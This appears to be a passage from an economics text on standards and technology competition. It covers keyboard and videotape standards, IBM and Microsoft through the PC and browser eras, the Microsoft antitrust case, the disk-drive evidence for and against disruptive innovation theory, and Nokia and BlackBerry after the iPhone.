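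The disagreement is partly about what "better" means. Betamax had a reputation for a sharper picture, but VHS offered a second hour of tape, which was more useful to someone who wanted to record a film while out for the evening. Nobody has shown that VHS buyers as a group would have been happier if Betamax had won, and the case that VHS was a market failure is weaker than the case that QWERTY was.

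### Whether markets get stuck with the wrong product

Keyboards and video recorders show that a market can settle on one standard within ten or fifteen years, but they are much weaker evidence that markets settle on bad standards. Liebowitz and Margolis add that computer users have repeatedly abandoned established standards, as when the operating system DOS replaced CP/M and Windows replaced DOS.

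Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory experiments to test how likely people are to stay with an inferior product over time. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they found no case in which it happened and concluded that theorists had imagined a danger that hardly exists in real markets. That conclusion goes too far, because volunteers in an experiment don't have years of practice on one keyboard or a shelf full of cassettes, and these investments make it hard to switch. The experiments are still evidence against the simpler idea that people stay with a worse product merely because others use it.

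A standard can also outlast the lead of the firm that introduced it. Nobody owned the QWERTY layout, and several of Remington's competitors did well after adopting it. JVC let other companies make VHS recorders and had to compete with them. A market's shift to a single standard protects a firm only if that firm controls the standard, as Microsoft did with Windows.

Converters, which let users of one product share in the benefits of another, slow tipping. In the numerical example above, suppose a converter gives each buyer of A half the benefit of every earlier buyer of B, and vice versa. A then has to be six buyers ahead to win over B's natural customers, and B has to be ten ahead to win over A's. The market takes 60 buyers to tip on average, compared with 15 without a converter. With a perfect converter it never tips, because every sale benefits both technologies equally, so all buyers can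 follow their own preference. Converters also help a market leave an old standard. Liebowitz and Margolis note that people who moved from DOS to Windows could keep their hardware, while moving to Apple's Macintosh meant replacing much of it.

However, the effect of cheap conversion depends on who can convert. On David's account, the market settled on QWERTY faster because typewriter makers could switch to it cheaply, while typists could not switch away from it. In the 1980s, the Apple IIc computer had a built-in switch between QWERTY and Dvorak. This removed the cost of changing the machine, but users still had to learn to type on the new layout.

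Using several competing products at once, which economists call multi-homing, has a similar effect. A business with two telephones in 1905 could reach the customers of both networks, so the smaller network was still worth joining. Rental shops that stocked both kinds of cassette likewise gave Betamax owners films to rent. A better new product also gains users more easily if people can try it without giving up what they already have. Multi-homing helps less when the second product is expensive or slow to learn. Few households wanted to buy two video recorders, and learning a second keyboard layout takes about a hundred hours.

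## IBM and Microsoft at the arrival of the personal computer and the internet

IBM designed the personal computer that became the industry's standard, but within ten years Microsoft and Intel controlled that standard. Microsoft then faced a similar threat from the web browser and defeated it, partly by breaking the law. The arrivals of the personal computer and the browser were both platform shifts, in which other firms begin to make products for a new base technology.

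### IBM's lead in large computers

IBM led the market for large business computers, or mainframes, from the 1950s. Common estimates put its share at about 70 percent in the 1960s and 1970s. Its early product lines could not run each other's programs, so a company that outgrew one machine had to rewrite its software whether it stayed with IBM or switched to another supplier. The System/360, introduced in 1964, was a family of large and small computers that ran the same programs and worked with the same disk drives. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) reports that the managers of all IBM's existing computer lines opposed the System/360. It then brought in more revenue than any other line of computers for over two decades.

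A bank that had spent ten years writing programs for its System/360 could move them unchanged to a larger IBM machine. Switching to a rival's computer at half the price could still cost the bank more, because it would have to rewrite those programs. IBM also invested heavily in service and support, as Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) note in a supplement to *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*. Its salespeople knew their customers well and strongly influenced which of the company's inventions reached the market. IBM was rarely first with a new technology, but it was very good at adding other people's ideas to its own machines.

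IBM did less well against Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which sold smaller "minicomputers" to engineers. When DEC began to threaten IBM's hold on business customers, IBM responded with the 4300. The mainframe division insisted that the 4300 use some mainframe technology, so it was partly compatible with IBM's mainframes and more expensive than DEC's machines, and most buyers rejected it.

Bresnahan and Greenstein studied thirty years of the computer industry and argue that the important competition was between platforms, meaning sets of compatible hardware and software, rather than between individual firms. They found that successful new platforms often served a new group of customers first and challenged the established platform only later, which they call "indirect entry". An engineer with no IBM programs, for example, lost nothing by choosing DEC, so the cost of switching away from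 IBM did not protect IBM in that market. By the time DEC approached IBM's customers, it already had a tested product and an income.

### Why IBM bought the processor and operating system

The first people to buy personal computers were also mostly not IBM's customers. In the 1970s they were mainly hobbyists and people who wanted to play games. Toward the end of the decade, companies began to buy the Apple II to run VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program, and IBM's managers saw that another firm might soon set the standard for office machines.

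A small IBM group in Boca Raton, Florida, got permission to build a personal computer in less than a year. Under IBM's normal methods, the decisions alone might have taken two or three years. The group therefore bought most of the parts from outside suppliers, including Intel's 8088 processor. It first wanted to use the CP/M operating system, but CP/M's owner feared that IBM would learn his trade secrets. The group turned instead to Microsoft, then a company of about 32 people, which bought a clone of CP/M and supplied it to IBM. IBM also published the machine's technical details so that other companies could make programs and accessories for it.

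IBM's chief executive, Frank Cary, protected the group developing the personal computer from the rest of the company. Any senior manager who objected to the project had to travel to headquarters at once to explain why, and over the next year nobody did. The IBM PC went on sale in 1981. The official forecast was a little over 200,000 machines, but the first models sold several million. By 1984 the PC division had revenue of more than $4 billion, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company if it had been independent.

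Bresnahan and colleagues defend IBM's decision to buy the processor and operating system from outsiders, which many people have since called a blunder. They argue that the market was about to settle on a standard and that a slower, more secretive IBM would probably have been too late. This is a good defense of using outside suppliers. It is a weaker defense of the contract that left Microsoft free to sell the same operating system to IBM's competitors, because it is less clear that IBM had to accept those terms to get an operating system quickly.

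### How control passed to Intel and Microsoft

The main part of the PC that belonged to IBM was the BIOS, a small program stored on a chip that starts the computer and passes instructions between the hardware and the operating system. IBM's copyright covered the code but not what the code did, so other companies wrote their own versions that behaved the same way. They could buy everything else, and Compaq and other manufacturers were soon selling "clones" that ran the IBM PC's programs and often cost less.

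A customer who replaced an IBM PC with a Compaq kept all their software. A customer who gave up Microsoft's operating system, or a processor compatible with Intel's, lost most of it. On a mainframe the switching costs had tied customers to IBM, but on a PC they tied customers to two of IBM's suppliers. (Intel kept its lead in processors for decades before it too declined.)

IBM could still have stayed ahead by making better PCs sooner, but Compaq brought out the first PC with Intel's 80386 processor. IBM then tried to regain control with the PS/2, a redesigned machine that attached expansion cards through an IBM-owned system called the Micro Channel. Old cards did not fit, and IBM stopped selling its popular older model, the PC/AT, in the United States. IBM's mainframe managers liked the new design because it would help PCs retrieve data from large computers, but few PC buyers wanted to do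 that yet. In 1988 a group of clone makers announced a competing design that accepted the old cards. By the early 1990s the industry followed Microsoft Windows, and IBM was one of many PC manufacturers.

IBM as a whole lost about $16 billion between 1991 and 1993, much of it the cost of closing plants and cutting staff. Competition from PC clones was only part of the reason. According to Bresnahan and colleagues, the serious challenge to the mainframe came roughly a decade after the PC's launch, and more from makers of minicomputers and workstations than from PC companies. Networks of smaller computers were taking over work that companies had bought mainframes to do.

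IBM kept its lead in mainframes, but the market was worth much less than before, and the company's growth came increasingly from services. Its share of the mainframe market therefore shows decades of leadership but not the worst crisis in the company's history.

### The applications barrier around Windows

Microsoft's position in the 1990s resembled IBM's in the 1970s because customers' software tied them to each company's products. Windows had over 95 percent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs, according to LexPlug's *United States v. Microsoft Corporation*, a summary for law students. Its share would still have exceeded 80 percent with Apple's Macintosh included, according to the trial court's ruling, published by PBS.

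The court attributed Microsoft's lasting lead to an "applications barrier to entry". People want an operating system that runs many programs, and software companies write programs for operating systems that many people use. Suppose a program will sell to one user in a hundred at a profit of $10 a copy. It earns $10 million on an operating system with 100 million users, but only $200,000 on one with 2 million. If adapting the program costs $1 million, a company would lose money doing so for the smaller system, which therefore stays small. The court found that this barrier would keep rivals out even if Microsoft charged well above the competitive price for a long time.

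Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson counted about 70,000 Windows programs and concluded that a newcomer could not afford to create that many. The Cato Institute's *Microsoft's Applications Barrier to Entry* criticizes this reasoning. One objection to the judge's conclusion is that nobody uses 70,000 programs, and Bell's early rivals had done well with small networks by starting in a single neighborhood. The maker of a new operating system would have had more trouble finding a group of users with similar needs, because a dentist, an architect and an accountant might all use the same word processor but each also need a different specialized program. The barrier was therefore real, but a newcomer would probably have needed fewer than 70,000 programs to get started.

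### Netscape and Java

A program that ran inside a web browser could avoid the barrier because it would work on any computer with that browser, even one that didn't run Windows. Java, a programming language from Sun Microsystems, offered something similar. The browser and Java were both "middleware", software that sits between the operating system and other programs. If enough developers had written for them, a buyer could have chosen an operating system without worrying about which programs it ran. Middleware would then have been the kind of converter that keeps a market from tipping.

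Microsoft's managers knew about the web early but thought there was little money in it. In April 1994 they considered making a browser but decided only to help Windows PCs connect to the internet. Windows had about 100 million users at the time, while perhaps 4 to 6 million people used any wide-area network. The company was also building its own online service, MSN, on technology it would control.

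By the spring of 1995 Netscape's browser was spreading quickly, and other companies were writing software for it. A group of Microsoft employees who had been studying the web without permission arranged an evening of browsing for the chief executive, Bill Gates. A month later he warned in a memo titled "The Internet Tidal Wave" that a browser might take over the functions of an operating system. Microsoft then put as many as 4,500 people into a separate internet division. The first version of its browser, Internet Explorer, was much worse than Netscape's, but the fourth, in 1997, was nearly as good.

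Internet Explorer was nearly as good as Netscape's browser but arrived two years later, so Microsoft also needed to control how people got their browsers if it was to change the standard. It had a chance because so many people were buying their first computer. Suppose Netscape had all 10 million existing users, and 20 million more people bought their first PC the following year. If 80 percent of those buyers kept the preinstalled Internet Explorer, it would end the year with 16 million users and Netscape with 14 million, even if no existing user switched.

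Microsoft's contracts required PC manufacturers to include Internet Explorer, and it threatened those that also supplied Netscape. It paid small internet providers to distribute only its browser. The largest provider, America Online (AOL), wanted a place on the Windows desktop instead of money, and Microsoft agreed, although this helped AOL compete with MSN. Bresnahan and colleagues write that Microsoft's slow start had left it with "no legal way to win the browser war". Microsoft spent heavily on a free product to protect the profits of another one, which is an example of the preemption incentive.

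### The case and the remedy

The federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. Judge Jackson ruled that the company had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in operating systems, tried to monopolize the browser market, and tied its browser to Windows. Microsoft appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the main part of the first finding. Microsoft had broken the law by restricting what PC manufacturers could do with the Windows desktop, by mixing browser code into Windows so that users could not safely remove it, and by making exclusive deals with internet providers. It had also threatened to stop making Office for the Macintosh unless Apple favored Internet Explorer. The court ruled that Microsoft could lawfully make its own incompatible version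 of Java, but could not mislead developers into writing programs that worked only on Windows. It rejected the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolize browsers and sent the tying claim back for reconsideration, after which the government dropped that claim.

Nobody could prove that Netscape or Java would have grown into a real alternative to Windows. The court did not require such proof, because requiring it would have let a monopolist lawfully destroy any challenger that was still small.

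Judge Jackson had ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software. The appeals court canceled the order because he had held no hearing on the remedy and had not adequately explained it. The court also removed him from the case for discussing it with journalists. The Justice Department then dropped the break-up and negotiated a settlement, which a new judge approved in 2002. Microsoft had to let PC manufacturers install and promote competing browsers, stop punishing those that did, and disclose the technical information that other companies' software needed to work with Windows. The last of these obligations expired in 2011.

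People disagree about whether the settlement helped later entrants. It came too late for Netscape, and Internet Explorer's share kept rising to more than 90 percent. Windows also kept its monopoly on PCs. But Firefox and later Google's Chrome took most of Internet Explorer's users, and the settlement prevented Microsoft from using the methods that had worked against Netscape. Google's search engine reached most of its early users through Internet Explorer, so Microsoft could have tried to steer them to its own search engine. Some people think the lawsuit made Microsoft too cautious to try.

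The 2002 antitrust settlement is probably not the only reason Microsoft left room for Google. Years earlier, Microsoft had dissolved its separate internet division and put the Windows managers in charge of the browser. The main reason may be that it had lost interest in the web as a business of its own.

### Conflict over shared assets

IBM and Microsoft each created an independent unit for the new technology and later ended its independence. Bresnahan and colleagues attribute this to what they call diseconomies of scope, the extra costs of running two businesses in one firm. A company can build a second factory for a new product, but its old and new businesses usually have to share one reputation. They compare this with a credit rating. In the 2008 financial crisis, one small unit of the insurer AIG ruined the credit of all the others, however well they were run.

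IBM's mainframe customers wanted reliable machines and advance notice of any change, while PC buyers wanted new models quickly and would tolerate some failures. In 1983 IBM launched the PCjr, a home computer with a keyboard so bad that people mocked it. Later, a supplier's faulty hard drives caused problems in the PC/AT. Smaller computer companies often survived such mistakes, but IBM's mainframe managers complained that the PC failures were damaging the reputation they relied on to sell mainframes.

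The two businesses also fought over distribution. The PC division sold through shops such as Sears, often to companies that IBM's salespeople considered their customers, and the salespeople earned no commission on those sales. In January 1985 the division lost control of its sales to dealers and its remaining independence. Its products then had to go through the same consultations as every other IBM product, a process that Compaq's products did not face.

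At Microsoft, the browser group wanted Internet Explorer to run on every computer, including Macintoshes and those running old versions of Windows. The Windows group wanted the best new software to run only on the latest Windows, so that people would upgrade. Gates sided with the browser group while Netscape was a threat and with the Windows group afterwards. Many of the people who had built the internet business left.

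Unlike the replacement effect, the explanation based on conflict between divisions applies even when the new product takes no sales from the old one. IBM is better evidence for it than Microsoft, because IBM's divisions were already in conflict in the early 1980s, when the PC had displaced almost none of the company's sales. At Microsoft the two explanations are hard to separate. A successful independent browser might have destroyed the value of Windows, which alone was a good reason to keep the browser under control. Bresnahan and colleagues accept that Microsoft's choice may have been the most profitable one.

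They also say IBM's loss of technical leadership in PCs was inevitable once the division had lost its independence. That is harder to accept, because an independent division would still have faced clones that ran the same software and would still have depended on Microsoft. It might have released a PC with the next processor before Compaq did and kept a larger share of the market, but it's not clear how it would have regained control of the standard.

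### Microsoft's recovery through cloud computing

The 2012 chapter said Microsoft had little role in mass-market computing on the internet. Microsoft's later success in cloud computing is therefore a useful test of the chapter's argument. Cloud customers rent processing power and storage in a provider's data centers. Amazon opened this market in 2006, and Microsoft followed with its Azure service in 2010. Azure's revenue passed $75 billion in the year to June 2025.

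Cloud computing also threatened an old business, because a company that rents its computers has less reason to buy Microsoft's software for its own. But the theory predicts trouble only when the old and new businesses need different things from the assets they share, and here they mostly needed the same things. Azure's customers were largely the corporate technology departments that already bought Windows and Office. They valued reliability and long contracts, and Microsoft's existing sales force could sell them both kinds of product.

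Where the businesses did conflict, Microsoft eventually favored the new one. Azure was first built around Windows, but many customers wanted Linux, a free competing operating system, and from 2012 Azure let them run it. In 2014 Satya Nadella, who had run the cloud business, became chief executive. Under him Microsoft released Office for Apple's iPad and, in 2018, split the Windows group among other parts of the company. IBM had done the opposite in 1985, when it made its PC division fit in with the mainframe business.

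The old business does not always win such a conflict. It is less clear whether the theory could have predicted this result, since it is easy to decide that two businesses had compatible needs after both have done well. Part of the change may have a simpler explanation. By 2014 Windows had failed on phones and PC sales had stopped growing, so Microsoft had less to lose by putting another business first. Microsoft recovered without regaining its old position. It continued to lead its old market, but in the newer cloud market it was still second to Amazon in 2025.

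## The hard disk drive industry and the theory of disruptive innovation

Bresnahan and colleagues traced IBM's and Microsoft's trouble with new products to conflict between divisions. In the theory of disruptive innovation, leading firms instead have trouble because they pay close attention to their best customers. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, based the theory on the makers of hard disk drives, which store a computer's data on spinning magnetic disks. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) recalls a friend's remark that geneticists study fruit flies because a generation lasts only a day. Disk drives also had short generations, of a few years each. Other researchers have since used the same industry to test the theory.

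### Smaller drives for new customers

Disk diameter defined each generation of drives. Mainframes used 14-inch drives, and minicomputers used 8-inch drives, which followed in 1978. Desktop computers used 5.25-inch drives from 1980, and desktops and portables used 3.5-inch drives later in the decade.

Each new size was at first worse by the measures that existing customers cared about. In 1981 a typical 8-inch drive held 60 megabytes and cost about $3,000, while a 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes and cost about $2,000. The smaller drive therefore cost four times as much per megabyte, and it took about five times as long to find data. Minicomputer makers had no reason to want it, but desktop computer makers did because it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and fitted inside their machines.

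The leading firms changed with each new drive size. Newcomers such as Shugart Associates and Quantum led in 8-inch drives, Seagate in 5.25-inch drives and Conner Peripherals in 3.5-inch drives. Igami's 2013 draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* reports that only about half of the major firms making one size ever made the next. Those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

Seagate is Christensen's best example. By 1985 its engineers had built working 3.5-inch prototypes, and its marketing staff showed them to the company's main customers, who made desktop computers. These customers wanted more capacity at a lower cost per megabyte and had little use for a smaller drive. Seagate's managers cut their sales forecasts and shelved the project. Conner began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987 with financial backing from Compaq. For several years, Compaq bought 70 percent of Conner's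 output. Seagate followed in 1988, after Conner had established itself.

Established firms usually led when a new technology gave existing customers more of what they already wanted, such as denser recording. Christensen (1993), in *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, credits the in-house drive divisions of IBM and Control Data with many of the key technologies that the rest of the industry used. So the companies that missed the smaller drives could do difficult research and bring the results to market.

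### The theory in steps

Christensen called an innovation sustaining if it improves a product by the measures that mainstream customers already value. A disruptive innovation is at first worse by those measures, but it is cheaper, smaller or more convenient, which appeals to customers whom the leaders neglect. *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its 2003 sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*, which Christensen wrote with Michael Raynor, describe roughly this sequence:

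1. Established firms improve their product every year for their most profitable customers.
2. The improvements outrun what most customers can use, which Christensen calls overshoot.
3. A newcomer sells a disruptive product to people at the bottom of the market, or to people who had no such product before.
4. The established firms could make the new product too, but they don't, because it earns less and their best customers don't want it.
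5. The new product improves until it is good enough for the main market, and the established firms lose that market.

Suppose a computer maker needs 40 megabytes of storage in each machine. A large drive holds 60 megabytes, a small one holds 10, and both capacities double every two years. After four years the large drive holds 240 megabytes and the small one 40. The large drive still holds six times as much, but the computer maker can't use the extra capacity, so it chooses by physical size and price. But if the computer maker's needs also double every two years, the small drive always holds a quarter of the storage required and can't replace the large one.

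An older theory also explains why firms can fail when the new technology looks simple. In 1990 Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described architectural innovation, which changes how a product's parts fit together but leaves the parts mostly the same. A portable fan has the same motor and blades as a ceiling fan, but its maker has to solve different problems of size, noise and safety. A company builds its knowledge of how the parts interact into its departments and habits, so its engineers may misjudge a new arrangement even when they understand every part.

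Smaller disk drives were architectural innovations too, so both theories predict trouble for established firms. Henderson and Clark's theory implies that such a firm will try to make the new product and do it badly, while Christensen's implies that the firm could make it well but decides not to. Seagate's working prototypes support Christensen's theory, and so does the history of the next size, the 2.5-inch drive. Its design changed again, but it sold mainly to portable computer makers that already bought 3.5-inch drives, and the large 3.5-inch makers seem to have dominated its early market. This suggests that established firms had struggled with earlier sizes more because the customers changed than because the design did.

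### Did experience hold firms back?

If listening to existing customers makes firms miss new markets, firms with the most experience serving those customers should be the least likely to enter new markets. King and Tucci (2002), in *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches*, tested this prediction on all 174 organizations that made hard disk drives between 1976 and 1995. They measured a firm's experience by its past sales of older drive sizes, giving more weight to recent sales, and controlled for differences such as nationality and parent company size.

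More experienced firms were more likely to enter. A firm with experience one standard deviation above the average had nearly 1.9 times the odds of making the next size in the following year, which would raise a 5 percent chance to about 9 percent. Having moved to a new size before did not make a firm more likely to do it again.

King and Tucci also estimated what would have happened if firms had made the opposite choice. They could not simply compare the firms that entered with those that stayed out, because stronger firms were more likely to enter. They therefore modeled the decision and the later sales together. For the move to 5.25-inch drives, they estimated these average future sales, in drives:

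| | If they entered | If they stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that entered | 87,000 | 6,000 |
| Firms that stayed out | 18,000 | 3,000 |

Entry helped both groups but helped the more experienced firms far more, so the firms that entered were, on average, those with the most to gain. The estimates for the other firms don't prove that staying out was a mistake, because they leave out the cost of developing a drive and because each firm would have sold less if everyone had entered.

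Eight of the ten largest drive makers in 1995 had started with an earlier size, five of them with 14-inch drives. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each new generation of drives eliminated the previous generation's makers. But Christensen was mainly interested in the few leading firms, and King and Tucci accept that those firms may have had more inertia than the rest. They looked for a separate effect among the top five firms in each generation and found no significant effect, though with so few firms they could easily have missed one.

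King and Tucci's result is also compatible with the two-year delay that Igami reports, because they mostly compared established firms with each other, while Igami compared established firms with newcomers. An experienced drive maker could be quicker than an inexperienced one and still be slower than a company with no old drives to sell.

### What caused the delay

An established firm has a reason to delay a new drive, because it would take sales from the firm's old one (the replacement effect), and a reason to hurry, because rivals may move first (the preemption incentive). Its development costs may also be higher or lower than a newcomer's. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) estimates the size of each effect in the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, using industry data from 1981 to 1998.

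Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes. If they switched easily, a firm that introduced a 3.5-inch drive would lose many sales of its 5.25-inch drives. He then worked out production costs and the profit each firm would earn with any number of competitors making old drives, new drives or both. The fall in profit with each additional competitor shows how much a firm could gain by discouraging entry.

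Nobody had recorded what it cost each firm to develop the new drive, so Igami inferred the costs from the firms' decisions. If a firm passes up a drive that would add $50 million to its profits, for example, developing the drive presumably costs more than $50 million or will be more worthwhile later. In his model, firms look ahead and allow for what their competitors will do, and he searched for the development costs that best fitted the firms' actual choices. He could then simulate the industry's history with one incentive removed. In one simulation, established firms ignored the sales that their old drives would lose, and the change in their timing showed how much of the delay those lost sales had caused.

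The replacement effect explained at least 57 percent of the gap between established firms and newcomers (51 percent in the 2013 draft). Established firms also had strong preemption incentives and substantially lower development costs than newcomers, which should have made them faster, but the replacement effect outweighed both. Many firms could develop the 3.5-inch drive independently, so no established firm could keep everyone else out by moving first, as it could with the patent in Gilbert and Newbery's model.

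These results suggest that much of what looked like organizational inertia was a reasonable business decision. If bureaucracy or bad habits had slowed established firms, their estimated cost of developing the new drive should have been higher than that of new firms, but it was lower. However, the model assumes that managers foresaw the market fairly accurately. Managers could have waited because they wrongly thought nobody wanted small drives, or because they correctly calculated that small drives would ruin the sales of large ones. The data on when firms entered can't fully separate these explanations. Seagate's low sales forecasts point to the first, but Seagate also had a large 5.25-inch business to protect.

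### A test of 77 cases

Christensen and Raynor applied the theory far beyond disk drives, to department stores, steel mills, airlines and community colleges. King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, took 77 examples from the two books and surveyed and interviewed 79 experts about them. They avoided mentioning disruption until the end of each interview. They condensed the theory into four elements:

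| Element | Cases that had it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their product | 53 |
| The improvements overshot what customers needed | 17 |
| Established firms could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Only 9 percent of the cases therefore fitted the whole theory, among them Amazon, Salesforce and the accounting program QuickBooks. If the four elements were unrelated, about four or five cases would have had all of them by chance, so there is little sign that the elements tend to occur together.

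The experts often had a simpler explanation. Local butchers had not been improving their methods for decades when large meatpackers replaced them, and the meatpackers won because railroads let them ship beef from huge plants. Post offices could hardly have become email companies, though Christensen and Raynor had suggested they could. King and Baatartogtokh thought that changes in economies of scale played a part in at least 40 percent of the cases.

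In at least 30 percent of the cases, newcomers outnumbered established firms. Suppose 4 established firms and 36 newcomers try to develop a new kind of business, and each has the same chance of winning. There is a 90 percent chance that a newcomer will win, even though being established is no handicap. A list of markets in which newcomers replaced the leader can therefore look like evidence that established firms failed when it mostly reflects how many newcomers tried.

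In *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, on Digitopoly, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the test was too literal. He would treat the first element as a condition for using the theory, discard the 24 cases that lack it, and ignore overshoot. One of the test's authors replied there that overshoot is essential because it gives the newcomer its opening. Gans has the stronger argument on this point, because in the storage example above, the small drive would have reached 40 megabytes just as soon if the large one had stayed at 40 throughout. The theory instead requires the new product to improve faster than customers' needs grow.

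Gans would count how many of the remaining 53 cases ended badly for the established firms. The published totals show only that this number is between 24 and 48. He also wants a stricter definition of failure than "floundering", which would lower the number.

In MIT Sloan Management Review's follow-up debate, *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than four elements, that over 40 earlier articles had already tested it, and that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries. The last objection is fair, since most cases rested on one person's judgment. King and Baatartogtokh had already argued that a few mistaken experts would not change the overall result, which seems right given that only seven of the 77 cases fit all four elements. Christensen and Raynor had also picked all 77 cases themselves as examples of the theory.

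That choice of cases limits what a count of them can show. Brent Goldfarb, a business professor quoted in the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *The Myth of 'Disruptive Innovation'* (2015), says that Christensen appears to have collected cases in which established firms lost to newcomers. To learn how often disruptive products succeed, one would also need cases in which they failed, which few books cover.

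### Lepore's objections and the failed forecasts

The best-known attack on the theory came from the historian Jill Lepore, who re-examined Christensen's case studies in The New Yorker in 2014. *Deflating Disruption Theory*, from the Tuck School of Business, says she found them weak in several ways. She disputed his account of Seagate, which he had presented as a victim of the 3.5-inch drive but which was the largest company in the industry in 1997, when his book came out. She also argued that Christensen had judged winners and losers too early, and that many of the businesses leading the industry in the 1980s were still there decades later, sometimes under new owners.

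Lepore was right about what became of Seagate, but Seagate did make the kind of mistake the theory describes. King and Baatartogtokh cite an industry expert who agreed that Seagate had overlooked the 3.5-inch drive and temporarily lost its lead. He added that Seagate and its competitors responded well to such threats most of the time. A large firm could therefore survive the mistake.

Forecasts are a harder test of the theory than case studies, which can be chosen after the result is known. In the 1990s Christensen and his coauthor Joseph Bower warned that drive makers were ignoring the new 1.8-inch drive in an "eerily familiar" way. When an executive at Conner publicly disagreed, they told him he was making the mistake they had described. The 1.8-inch drive was used in some products, notably early iPods, but it never displaced the larger sizes, and manufacturers have stopped making it. In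 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-ray imaging. Instead, scanners based on X-rays and magnetic resonance improved so much that ultrasound remained a specialized tool.

Christensen's most famous wrong prediction was that Apple would not succeed with the iPhone. He told BusinessWeek in a 2007 interview that this followed from the theory, but Apple went on to beat the established phone makers. The iPhone counted as a sustaining innovation because it was an expensive, better phone for customers who already bought good phones. Established phone makers had strong reasons to fight for those customers, and the theory predicts that established firms usually win such fights.

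Christensen later argued that he had compared the iPhone with the wrong product. He said it was a sustaining innovation among phones but disruptive to the laptop, because it gave people a simpler way to get online. This fits a refinement of the theory in *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018), in which a product is disruptive only relative to a particular competitor. This may well explain what happened to laptops, but it doesn't explain why phone makers lost a contest that, under the theory, they should have won. A forecaster in 2007 would also have had to know which comparison mattered.

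Christensen and colleagues present such corrections as normal scientific progress. The original theory covered only products that enter at the bottom of an existing market. After finding cases that didn't fit, Christensen added products that create a new market, such as Sony's pocket radio. Other research found that some leaders do survive disruption, often by giving the new business to a separate unit. In one study of newspapers, the paper that kept its lead in the move to digital had set up such a unit from the start. Goldfarb objects that adjusting a theory to each awkward case makes it impossible to refute. Managers can at least try using separate units, and researchers can check whether they help. IBM's personal computer group had done well while it was left alone.

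### What survives, and the three remaining makers

King and Baatartogtokh recommend treating the theory as "a warning rather than a prediction". Managers do sometimes dismiss a product because it looks bad by familiar measures. The meatpackers Swift and Armour ignored boxed beef because it was frozen and their own attempts at frozen beef had failed, and later regretted it. Disk drives fit the narrower claim well, since established firms tended to be late with products that their existing customers did not want. But experience helped these firms enter new markets, most of the largest makers came from earlier generations of drives, and the wish to protect old sales explains more than half of the delay.

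New firms also stopped entering the industry. Igami and Uetake (2016) describe how about a dozen global drive makers merged into three over twenty years. Their simulations suggest that competition authorities should block mergers once five or fewer firms remain. Allowing fewer mergers keeps more competitors in the market, but it also makes drive companies less valuable because their owners lose the chance to sell to a rival.

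The three were Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba. IBM, the inventor of the hard disk, had sold its drive business to Hitachi, and Western Digital had later bought that business. Seagate had bought Conner in 1996, nine years after Conner beat it to the 3.5-inch market.

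## Nokia and BlackBerry after the iPhone

When Apple released the iPhone in 2007, the Finnish company Nokia made about half of the smartphones sold worldwide. By 2013 its share was about 3 percent, and it had agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. BlackBerry, a brand of the Canadian company Research In Motion, grew to a fifth of the market in 2009 and then shrank to 2 percent. This is probably the fastest well-documented loss of a large lead in technology. Nokia's market value fell from $156 billion in October 2007 to $7.5 billion in June 2012, according to INSEAD's *The Nokia Story* (2025).

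### Rising sales and falling shares

| Year | Smartphones sold | Nokia | BlackBerry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 122 million | 49.4% (60 million) | 9.6% (12 million) |
| 2008 | 139 million | 43.7% (61 million) | 16.6% (23 million) |
| 2009 | 172 million | 38.9% (67 million) | 19.9% (34 million) |
| 2010 | 297 million | 34.0% (101 million) | 16.0% (47 million) |
| 2011 | 486 million | 15.9% (77 million) | 10.8% (52 million) |
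| 2012 | 680 million | about 5% (34 million) | 5.0% (34 million) |
| 2013 | 968 million | about 3% (30 million) | 1.9% (19 million) |

Most of the market shares up to 2011 come from a table on a University of North Dakota website. BlackBerry's later shares come from the market research firm Gartner (2014), and Nokia's 2012 share comes from the radio station WFDD. Nokia's figure for 2013 is an estimate based on sales of all phones with Microsoft's operating system, most of which Nokia made. Several of the unit figures are the share multiplied by total sales. Other counts of market share differ from these by up to three percentage points.

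Both companies' phone sales kept rising for years after the iPhone appeared, Nokia's until 2010 and BlackBerry's until 2011. Elmer-DeWitt (2010), in *Chart*, reported that Nokia was selling 57 percent more smartphones in early 2010 than a year before, but Apple's sales had grown by 132 percent. Sales figures reassured people inside Nokia. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016), a manager says that phones with old-fashioned keyboards sold so well that some colleagues asked why Nokia should make touch-screen phones at all.

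Nokia's existing customers also protected it less as the market grew. Nokia sold about 290 million smartphones from 2007 to 2010. In 2012 alone, people bought 582 million iPhones and Android phones. Many of these buyers had never owned a smartphone, so they had no apps or habits to give up by choosing a newer system.

### From handsets to app stores

Nokia had been very good at making many kinds of phone cheaply and getting them into shops. It introduced 36 models in 2004. When Motorola's slim Razr became popular in the mid-2000s, Nokia reorganized, cut its costs and soon recovered its lost sales. *The curse of agility* (Lamberg, Lubinaitė and colleagues, 2021) suggests that Nokia's managers expected to deal with the iPhone in the same way, by copying it.

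In 2008 Apple and Google opened stores where outside developers could sell apps for the iPhone and Android phones. An app store is a two-sided network that connects phone buyers and developers, and each group benefits when the other is larger. The same effect had protected Windows, and it can tip a market toward one platform. Google also let any manufacturer use Android for free, so dozens of companies could add users to the same network.

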